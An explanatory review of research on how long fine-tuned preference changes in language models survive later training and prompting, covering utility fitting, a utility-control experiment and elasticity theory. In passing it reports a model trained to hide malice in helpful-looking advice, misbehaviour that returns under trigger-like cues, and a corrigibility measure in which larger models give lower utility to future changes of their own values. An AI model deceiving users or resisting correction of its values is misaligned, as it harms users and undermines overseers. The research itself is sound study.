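# How long fine-tuned preference changes last in language models under later training and prompting

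## Preferences, fine-tuning and what it means for a change to last

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Further training on a chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning. It changes a model's skills and also its preferences, such as which of two policies it endorses, which tasks it picks and how it ranks one state of the world against another. Sometimes a developer changes these preferences on purpose, for instance to remove a political slant. When other people later train or prompt the same model, the new preference may or may not last. Finding out requires a way to measure preferences.

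"Prefer" is shorthand here. A model prefers one thing to another if it reliably picks it, and nothing follows about feelings or wants.

### Measuring preferences by forced choice

The usual way to measure a model's preferences is to ask it to choose between options many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, which they call outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, sampling the model's answers so that they could differ between runs. The share of answers that goes to an outcome measures how firmly the model prefers it.

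They also swapped the two options and asked again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered A when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, and still answered A when the two changed places. With $10,000 on offer it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split. A simple bias towards the letter A would produce the same answers on the $3,000 pair, but their interpretation is plausible because the model chose consistently at $1,000 and $10,000, and because averaging improves predictions of its other choices. Training can shift a letter bias, and a test that uses only one order would record that shift as a changed preference.

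Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to query in full. The procedure therefore starts with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome is compared with the same number of others. It then favours pairs in which the preference looks close or an outcome has rarely been tested.

### From choices to utilities

A table of choice percentages is hard to compare across models, so researchers compress it into one number per outcome, a utility. The standard tool is the Thurstonian model, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces to Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. It treats the value of outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The mean is the utility. The variance captures how much the model wavers. If the draws for x and y are independent, then

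P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

In an example with made-up numbers, "You receive a horse" has mean 1.04 and variance 0.36, and "You receive a kayak" has mean 0.20 and variance 0.64. The means differ by 0.84, and the variances sum to 1, whose square root is 1. Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, so the model should choose the horse about 80% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the kayak's mean to 1.88 and changes nothing else, the difference becomes −0.84, and the model should choose the kayak about 80% of the time.

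The model's predictions depend only on differences between utilities, so adding five to every mean changes none of them. They also depend on the noise convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every σ at 1, and the original gap of 0.84 would then predict 72% for the horse instead of 80%. Researchers can compare utilities from before and after training only if they have put both fits on the same scale. The closely related Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one (*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, 2025).

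The basic check on fitted utilities is whether they predict choices that were not used in the fit. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fits passed a threshold of 85% accuracy on such choices. But the paper also tested whether a highly ranked outcome acts as an incentive when offered as a reward for good work, and it reports a gap between utilities and behaviour.

A model's preferences may also not fit a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four sets of comparisons and found cycles that no single ranking with independent noise can explain. In one moral dilemma, an OpenAI model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing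 the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, though one ranking was enough for some models and tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for their largest models, but they used different items, so how common cycles are probably depends on what is compared. If the mixture account is right, fine-tuning could change a fitted utility just by changing how often the model uses each ranking, without changing the rankings themselves.

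### Where training can install a preference, and where it can disturb one

Mazeika and colleagues then trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizen assembly. This is an example of utility control, which is training meant to replace a model's fitted utilities with those of a chosen target. They started with a finished assistant, but a developer can intervene at several points.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then go through midtraining on 100 billion tokens and train on a further 50 or 100 billion to learn to handle long documents. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning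 (RL).

| Stage | What the model trains on | Bearing on a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | Gives the model leanings that nobody chose individually |
| Midtraining | More specialised text, usually mixed with general text | Can install a preference through documents; all later stages can disturb it |
| SFT | Example answers to reproduce | Can install a preference directly, or disturb one from midtraining |
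| DPO | Pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected | Installs whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones |
| RL | The model's own answers, scored by a reward | Reinforces whatever earns reward, intended or not |
| A customer's fine-tuning | The customer's own data | Can install new preferences and disturb everything above |

The boundaries between training stages are loose, and their order is not fixed. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as SFT, RL, SFT again and RL again, so a single stage can add one thing while disturbing what an earlier stage added.

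A Swiss project provides an example of both. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained their smaller model with SFT, then RL, then DPO, and finished with a short stage that teaches a published charter of values. That last stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours. The DPO stage just before it scored answers only for helpfulness, yet it raised the model's charter score by 22.5 points. The developers wanted this side effect, but there is no general reason to expect side effects to go the way developers want.

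How long a preference change lasts may also depend on how later training changes the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each large weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. A developer can keep the addition as a separate file or merge it into the weights.

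### Retention

Measuring how much of a change has lasted requires taking the same score before the targeted training, just after it, and after any later training or prompting.

Retention = (score after disturbance − score before installation) / (score after installation − score before installation)

In the horse and kayak example, the score is the share of choices that go to the kayak, which is 20% before installation and 80% after. If the share is still 80% after later training, retention is 100%. If it falls to 50%, half the installed change is gone and retention is 50%. At 20%, the model is back where it started and retention is 0%. At 8%, retention is −20%, meaning the model now chooses the horse more often than it did before installation.

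Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) provide real figures in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They edited the weights of five models along an internal direction associated with short answers, then fine-tuned each model on general instruction data. The same arithmetic applies to brevity, although it is a matter of style and not a utility. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens for four of the models.

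| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After later SFT | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% |

The same kind of edit followed by the same kind of training had results ranging from total loss of the edit's effect to overshoot, which is a good reason to distrust a retention figure from one model.

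The formula is unreliable when installation barely moved the score, because the tiny denominator magnifies sampling noise. After a change from 50% to 54%, a random two-point drop looks like the loss of half the preference. The formula can also mislead when scores have a ceiling. Suppose that training had raised the kayak's mean to 3.04, for a 98% share, and that later training then reversed exactly half of the gain in utility. The share would fall to 72%, so retention would be 50% measured in utility but 67% measured in choices.

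Later training can also change the score by itself. When Glass and colleagues applied RL to models they had never edited, average answer length fell from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. The edited models averaged 59.4 tokens after RL, so most of their brevity came from the edit, but some came from RL. Separating the two effects requires a matched control, meaning a model that gets the later training but not the installation.

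### Four fates of an installed preference

To establish that a model with 0% retention has gone back to its prior preferences, a researcher has to compare its whole pattern of choices with the original one. Even a close match would not show that later training had undone the earlier changes inside the network. Across the runs of Glass and colleagues, later fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, an average that includes runs where the old behaviour largely came back.

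The model may instead have moved to a third set of preferences. Suppose it originally ranked the horse above the kayak and the kayak above a parrot, and training moved the kayak to the top. After further training, it ranks the parrot first, the horse second and the kayak last. Retention on the horse-and-kayak pair could be 0%, even though the model hasn't returned to its original preferences. Only a test over many outcomes would detect this, for instance by correlating the new utilities with both the original and the installed ones.

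A change may also survive in some contexts and not in others. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning. Common remedies could make the misbehaviour disappear from standard tests, but cues that resembled the original training data, such as a code template, still triggered it. A preference that seems to have disappeared might persist in the same way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a sensible check for behaviours planted with a trigger, which is to measure how often the behaviour occurs on prompts with the trigger and on prompts without it. With an ordinary preference, though, nobody may know what the trigger is.

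Finally, a preference may disappear from a model's answers and still be quick to relearn. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the dropped rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps, and they could still use the rules to interpret text. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models regained a lost language in 14.3% fewer steps than comparison models needed. Neither experiment involves preferences, so it is not established that lost preferences behave the same way. This would be easy to test by retraining a model on a few examples of a preference it has lost and comparing the number of steps it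 needs with the number needed by a model that never had the preference.

### Prompting is a separate question

A prompt, unlike fine-tuning, leaves a model's weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed. That effect can still be large. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the tasks that Google's Gemma-3-27B chose to do. When the model was instructed to play an evil character, its utilities correlated at −0.146 with its default ones, compared with 0.975 when it was told "You are a helpful assistant". Gilg and colleagues also measured a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained, using LoRA, to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with those of the standard model.

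The two negative correlations are almost the same size, but the change in Gemma disappears when the persona prompt is deleted, while the change in Llama is in the weights. Persistence under prompting means that an installed preference holds despite text that works against it, and persistence under training means that it holds after further training changes the weights. A preference could pass either test and fail the other. For example, a persona prompt might still override, for the length of a conversation, a preference that has survived months of further training.

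## The utility control experiment and what it did not test

The utilities fitted to commercial models' choices include trade-offs that few developers would defend. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied giving up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this ranking when asked directly. They concluded that correcting a model's visible answers was not enough, so they tried to replace the utilities themselves. Their experiment shows that training can install new preferences in a small model, but not how long those preferences last.

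### A target made of simulated votes

Mazeika and colleagues chose as their target a citizen assembly, a body of randomly selected members of the public who deliberate on a contested question. They simulated the assembly without human participants. From 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 possible pairs, they used 12,746 pairs as questions. For each question, they drew six citizen profiles from a 2023 US Census Bureau survey, giving age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then played each citizen and voted. For example, if four of the six preferred a horse to a kayak, the target probability for the horse was 4/6, or about 67%.

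The simulated citizens vote without deliberating, and each question gets its own six voters, so the procedure is closer to 12,746 tiny opinion polls than to an assembly. It makes each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability rather than taking party from the census data, which leaves out independents. The prompt also tells Democrats not to "assume far left ideologies" and Republicans not to "assume moderate ideologies". These instructions may be a sensible correction for a simulator that leans left, but they make the target's political position depend partly on the wording of one prompt.

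Six voters are also a noisy sample. If 60% of the simulated population prefers the horse, a majority of six random voters will pick the kayak about 18% of the time, and the vote will tie another 28%. On close questions, the majority label is not much better than a coin flip, and even a perfect copy of the population's preferences would score below 100%.

### The two losses

Mazeika and colleagues used these vote shares to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller Meta model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which here has two parts. The first part teaches the preferences:

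L_utility(θ) = E[ −p log P_θ(o₁ | q) − (1 − p) log P_θ(o₂ | q) ]

Here q is the question, o₁ and o₂ are the two answer tokens (such as "A" and "B"), and p is the share of the vote for o₁. P_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to a token, and E is the average over questions. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares, so it penalises overconfidence as well as picking the wrong side. With a 67% target for the horse, the loss is 0.64 if the model gives the horse 67%, 0.69 at 80%, and 1.54 at 99%.

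Nothing in this formula protects the rest of the model's abilities. That is the job of the second part:

L_LM(θ) = E[ Σ_l ‖h_θ^l(x) − h_θ₀^l(x)‖² ]

Here x is a text from Magpie-Pro-300k, a general instruction-following dataset, and θ₀ stands for the original weights. The hidden state h^l is the list of numbers that layer l computes from the text. The formula sums the squared distance between the new and original hidden states over all layers. Training minimises the plain sum of the two losses and leaves the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into token probabilities, frozen. Mazeika and colleagues made two passes over 10,196 training questions and kept the other 2,550 for testing.

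The second loss probably affects persistence, but it is hard to say in which direction. It rewards a model that matches the assembly's votes on preference questions and is internally unchanged on ordinary text. Later fine-tuning on ordinary text might leave the new preferences intact, because it mostly involves behaviour that the first training preserved. Or the new preferences might be tied to the forced-choice format and have little influence elsewhere, even before any further training. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

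### How much the preferences changed

On the 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, much more than the sampling error of about one percentage point.

The installed change is also only 17.4 percentage points. The fine-tuned model agreed with the simulated assembly on 90.6% of the questions, but the original model already agreed on 73.2%, presumably because many of the questions have an answer that almost anyone would choose. A model that had wholly reverted would therefore still score 73.2%. If later training cut the score to 81.9%, a developer could truthfully report that the model still agrees with the assembly more than four times in five, although retention would be only 50%.

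The original model disagreed with the majority on about 683 test questions, and the trained model disagreed on about 240. Most of the evidence about reversion would have to come from those few hundred questions, because the old and new preferences are largely the same on the rest.

The agreement score would also not show gradual erosion, because it records only which option the model favours. If the probability of the assembly's choice fell from 90% to 55%, the score would not change. The training targets were vote shares, but the paper gives no figure for how closely the trained model reproduced them.

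According to the paper's abstract, the method "generalizes to new scenarios". The test questions were new pairs of outcomes, but the data was split by question, not by outcome. Each outcome appears in 68 questions on average, about 55 of them in the training set, so the model had almost certainly seen nearly every test outcome many times. High accuracy on new pairs shows that the model learned something like an ordering and did not just memorise answers, but it is weak evidence about outcomes the model never saw in training.

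Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the model's free-form answers follow its utilities. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it named the option with the highest fitted utility. This score fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They call it "mostly preserved", which is fair, but the relative drop is almost a fifth, and they do not report the number of questions. The forced-choice answers may have changed without the free-form answers fully following, or the drop may be noise. This is the only reported test of the trained model outside the forced-choice format.

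The evidence on political bias is a two-dimensional plot. To make it, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities over 150 US policy proposals for several models and for more than 30 politicians and party averages, simulated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The two dimensions capture 74.0% and 8.8% of the variation. Most models cluster closely together, and the trained Llama sits apart from them. The paper describes the bias as "visibly reduced" but does not quantify the reduction. The same model simulated both the citizens used as the training target and the politicians used for comparison, so any flaw in how it represents American politics would affect both. The paper also reports no exchange rates between lives after training, although those trade-offs were a large part of the case for utility control.

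In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues describe the political and citizen-assembly experiments as proofs of concept, since language models stand in for people. That description seems right.

### Robustness checks on unmodified models

Every robustness check in the paper's appendix used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as OpenAI supplied them, not the retrained Llama.

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions from English into six languages. They altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, and rephrased the request. They also replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. The utilities they refitted after each change correlated highly with the others. In another test, they placed questions inside long logs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, and tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as more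 of the log appeared. GPT-4o-mini's utilities hardly changed. The researchers call this a test of "value drift", but it measured drift only over the length of a prompt and involved no further training.

These are good checks of the measuring method, but they cannot show that preferences trained with one question format would persist if the questions were translated into French or the labels were changed.

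Persona prompts that simulated politicians also changed fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the question. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. They did not test the retrained Llama with a prompt of this kind.

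| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of outcomes | Retrained Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with assembly up from 73.2% to 90.6% |
| Open-ended questions | Retrained Llama-3.1-8B | Utility maximisation down from 36.6% to 30.0% |
| US policy proposals | Retrained Llama-3.1-8B | Less political bias on a plot, no number |
| Language, syntax, phrasing, labels | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | High correlations |
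| Long software logs | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Little drift |
| Politician personas | Llama-3.3-70B | Correlations as low as 0.13 |
| System prompt or persona | Retrained Llama-3.1-8B | No test |
| Later training | Retrained Llama-3.1-8B | No test |

Later work gives reason to think the missing tests matter. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) object that checks like these vary only the surface of the prompt or add irrelevant text. They instead made the choice part of a task, such as writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script, and fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. One of their five models was the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Mazeika and colleagues started from.

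The five models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But in Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 1.69 times the smallest in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.47 times on average over the five models. Although Llama-3.1-8B was the least context-sensitive of the five, a researcher who measured its retrained version in one context before later training and in another afterwards could mistake normal variation between contexts for lost preferences.

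Changing the whole method of measurement makes a bigger difference. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applied five instruments to the same outcomes in eight models, and 87.6% of the preference signal specific to a model changed with the instrument. In 200 synthetic studies where all five instruments measured one planted set of preferences, that figure never exceeded 44.2%. The 90.6% agreement comes from a single instrument, the one that the training optimised. Other instruments may well find a smaller change.

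### Would a model object to having its preferences changed?

Mazeika and colleagues did measure something that sounds close to persistence. They call it corrigibility, the willingness to accept future changes to one's values. They take two outcomes and describe a future in which the model's preference between them has reversed. The severity of the reversal is the current difference in utility between the outcomes, which is 0.84 in the horse and kayak example. They add many such reversals to the list of outcomes and fit the utilities again. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of each reversal and the utility the model gives it. A negative score means that the model tends to give lower utility to reversals of stronger preferences.

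Larger models had lower corrigibility scores. Across models, corrigibility correlated at −0.64 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The caution is well placed and could go further. A model's rating of a described future does not directly affect how a training step changes its weights. The rating could matter only if it led the model to act differently during training, which the experiment did not test. The score may also partly reflect how bad the described future is, since strong preferences are often for plainly good things, and severely reversing them describes a plainly bad future. A model might rate "you would now rather have a kayak than save a dying child" very low without caring about the stability of its own values.

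Even a model that did resist changes to its values would not necessarily return to its original preferences. The corrigibility score concerns reversals of a model's current preferences, which after utility control are the assembly's. Resistance to change would then help the installed preferences last. Mazeika and colleagues did not report a corrigibility score for the retrained Llama.

### No direct follow-up

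The last result in the appendix on utility control is accuracy on the test questions. Mazeika and colleagues did not train the model further, and they reported no results for it under a system prompt, a persona or an adversarial prompt. The NeurIPS version has the same results for utility control and adds no test of whether the changed preferences last.

As of December 2026, no published follow-up appears to test directly whether the effects of utility control persist. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a similar method, fitting utilities to altered versions of models with 12,500 comparisons each. But it measures how decisive a model is, from 0 for complete ambivalence to 1 for a consistent ranking, so a model that went back from firm assembly preferences to equally firm old ones would score the same before and after.

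The missing experiment on the retrained Llama would not be hard to run, but its results would need careful interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in comparing models, which is that their outcomes describe changes from a baseline the prompt does not specify. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give little utility to "cancer has been cured". Later training that teaches a model new facts could therefore shift its utilities without changing its values.

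## Theories of why a model might return to its earlier preferences

Researchers disagree about what happens when later training weakens an installed preference. The model might return to its earlier preferences, or it might drift wherever the new data pushes it. A model that reliably returns would undo utility control even if all its later training were harmless, whereas one that follows its latest data would lose the new preferences only if that data worked against them.

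The best-known theory is elasticity, proposed by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. It holds that a fine-tuned model tends to move back towards its pretraining distribution, the pattern of text it would have produced before post-training. Moving towards that distribution is not quite the same as returning to the preferences the model had just before fine-tuning. The Llama model that Mazeika and colleagues retrained was already a finished assistant, so elasticity would move it past the assistant's preferences and towards those of the pretrained model.

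### Training as compression

A program that predicts text well can also compress it by giving likely text a short code. Text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so an answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an answer with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training lowers the average of −log p over the training text, which amounts to shrinking the compressed file.

Ji and colleagues treat pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning as one model compressing several datasets. They picture each dataset as a tree in which every branch adds a 0 or a 1 to a response, and the weight of a branch is the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size can store only the top levels of the tree. When it learns several datasets together, the weight it stores for each branch is the average across the datasets, weighted by their size.

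The compression rate γ for dataset Dᵢ is the compressed length divided by the original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalised rate:

γ(Dᵢ/D) = log M − γ(Dᵢ)

Here D is all the data combined and M is the number of endpoints in the stored part of the tree for Dᵢ. By this formula, a larger normalised rate means better compression. The paper's explanation of the formula reverses this, which looks like a slip, but it matters for the theorem.

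### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (such as pretraining text), a small one D₂ (such as alignment examples) and a still smaller perturbation D₃ (later fine-tuning). Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. When k is very large and l is very small, the theorem states that

dγ(D₂/D)/dl = Θ( k · dγ(D₁/D)/dl )

and that both derivatives are positive. The Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the perturbation grows, the normalised rate changes about k times as fast for the small dataset as for the large one.

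The proof assumes that the datasets do not overlap and are statistically independent. It also assumes that the probabilities at the endpoints of each tree follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset. Under this heavy-tailed distribution, a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues identify the Pareto assumption as the main weakness of their theory and call for studies of the real distribution.

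Suppose that the pretraining dataset D₁ has 1,000,000 examples and the alignment dataset D₂ has 1,000, so k is 1,000. Adding 100 new examples makes l 0.1. If the normalised rate for D₁ then changes by 0.0002, the rate for D₂ changes by roughly 0.2, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues interpret both changes as damage, which would mean that the model loses its alignment about 1,000 times as fast as its pretraining. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

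The sign problem undermines this interpretation. The proof uses the formula as printed, under which a rising rate means better compression. A toy case suggests that the problem is not only one of notation. It has eight possible responses and three datasets, each of which makes half of the responses three times as common as the other half, in patterns independent of one another. The large dataset is 100 times the size of the small one. Adding a little of the third dataset lengthens the code for the large dataset very slightly and shortens the code for the small one by about 100 times as much. The ratio matches the theorem, but the small dataset is compressed better, because the unrelated data dilutes the large dataset's pattern. The same happens with Pareto-distributed weights.

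The theorem also does not account for the order of training. Suppose the million pretraining examples favor a horse over a kayak 80% of the time, and the thousand alignment examples do so 10% of the time. The weighted average is 79.9%, so alignment would have had almost no effect to begin with. In practice, fine-tuning on a thousand examples can change a model a great deal because they come last. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

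### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues derive two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so training it away from that distribution is harder than training it back. The second, rebound, is that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction.

To test whether models resist moving away from their earlier behavior, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones (going forward) and later versions on answers written by earlier ones (going back). Training loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. In the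 closest comparison, it was 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward.

That result is consistent, but the two directions use different target texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, the loss would be lower going back even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier state.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The positive examples were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers to risky questions in the other. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to resistance once a model is close to its pretraining distribution.

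They also varied the models and the method:

| What they varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Larger models fell faster at first, then more slowly |
| Pretraining volume | TinyLlama after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens | More pretraining had the same effect |
| Training method | DPO instead of SFT for the negative stage | Same pattern on film reviews |
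| Direction | Negative examples first, then positive | Same pattern on film reviews |
| A much larger model | Qwen1.5 with 72 billion parameters | Rebound still present |

A fast initial fall is unsurprising, because a model that gives negative reviews a very low probability gets a strong correction from each one it trains on. The crossing of the curves is harder to explain without some kind of rebound, because we might expect a model with more positive training to stay more positive. The crossing is also hard to reconcile with the spring analogy, in which a dataset of 10,000 examples should act as a stiffer spring than one of 1,000.

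The bigger limitation is that every rebound run used opposing training. The experiments show that a small amount of contradictory data can undo a larger amount of alignment data, but not that a model returns to its earlier behaviour when later training is unrelated to the installed behaviour.

The results also date from June 2024, and the models are several generations old. Alignment training in the rebound runs used at most 10,000 examples, far fewer than a modern post-training sequence. The trend with model size is worrying if it continues, but the evidence for it comes from three small models and one check at 72 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues measured sentiment and safety, not choices between outcomes, so applying elasticity to fitted utilities is an extrapolation.

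### Elasticity in single training examples

In April 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues extended the theory from whole datasets to individual examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They proposed that some examples trigger reversion much more than others and can be identified by the size of their gradients. An example's gradient is the change in the model's weights that would most rapidly reduce the loss on that example. It tends to be large when the model's own answer would differ greatly from the target.

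In one study, researchers fine-tuned two aligned models, each on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless set of instructions and answers. The examples were the 20% with the largest gradients, a random 20%, or the 20% closest to the median. The researchers then measured how far each model was from its pretrained and aligned versions, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They also measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

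| Model | Gradients | Distance to pretrained | Distance to aligned | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

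Training on large-gradient examples left both models less safe and closer to their pretrained versions. This is better evidence for elasticity than the rebound runs, because Dolly contains no examples chosen to oppose safety training. Large steps probably don't explain the whole effect. When Bach and colleagues trained the Qwen model on four tasks in a row, capping gradient size lowered the attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting moderate-gradient examples lowered it to 10.2%.

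Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients point from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. In parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than moderate ones did. The correlation between gradient size and direction was 0.41 for a Qwen model and 0.18 for Llama. They found no such effect in the middle layers, and they call the analysis preliminary.

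The paper's own audit suggests a more mundane explanation. Answers in the large-gradient examples averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate-gradient ones, and many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or short factual questions. The aligned models usually wrote long answers. Training on short ones may have weakened the chatty assistant style, and some of the safety behaviour along with it, without any general tendency to return to earlier behaviour. An installed preference does not necessarily depend on style in this way.

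### Three rival accounts

An alternative explanation is rerouting, in which later training leaves the earlier change in the weights but bypasses it. In the clearest case, from Glass and colleagues, the models' old behaviour came back even though the weight edit stayed almost intact.

The probabilities that models give to text provide related evidence. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones until the safety score returned to its starting point. The models still gave the original safe answers a higher probability than before any safety training. In one series of runs with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of these answers was −1.38 at the start. After the reversal, it was −1.15 for a model with 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 for one with 1,024. Models with longer safety training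 also relearned safe behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues consider this compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain why the safety training left a trace.

Rerouting is a claim about what happens inside a model, so it can be true whether the model's behaviour returns to its old pattern or moves to a new one. The other two accounts are more direct alternatives to elasticity.

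On the coverage account, a model falls back on pretraining habits only in situations that the targeted training did not reach. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) hypothesise this about gaps in safety training in *Teaching Claude Why*. After utility control, similarly, a model might follow the citizen assembly on A-or-B questions but keep its old preferences when it writes an essay or carries out a task. A developer who discovered this a year later could easily mistake it for reversion, although the preference had never changed in those situations. Testing the model in many formats immediately after the training would prevent this mistake.

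The simplest theory is dilution, in which later training data contradicts the installed behaviour or displaces it. This theory doesn't assume that the model has any specific tendency to return to its earlier preferences. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that even benign supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact.

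Huang and colleagues' theory helps to show how dilution differs from elasticity. They split the effect of a training step into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's current state. In the simplest version, training on a token directly affects only that token's score. For a choice between two single-token answers, let S be the model's probability of the installed answer and p its share in the new data. The two forces are then

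driving = 2p − 1, rebound = 1 − 2S, sum = 2(p − S)

and the change in S has the same sign as the sum. Suppose that training raised a model's choice of the kayak from 20% to 80%, so S is 0.8. If the new data chooses the kayak half the time, the sum is −0.6 and the model moves towards 50%. If the new data chooses it 80% of the time, the forces cancel. The original 20% appears nowhere in the formula. Despite its name, the rebound force in this simple case doesn't pull the model back to where it started. The model just moves towards the data.

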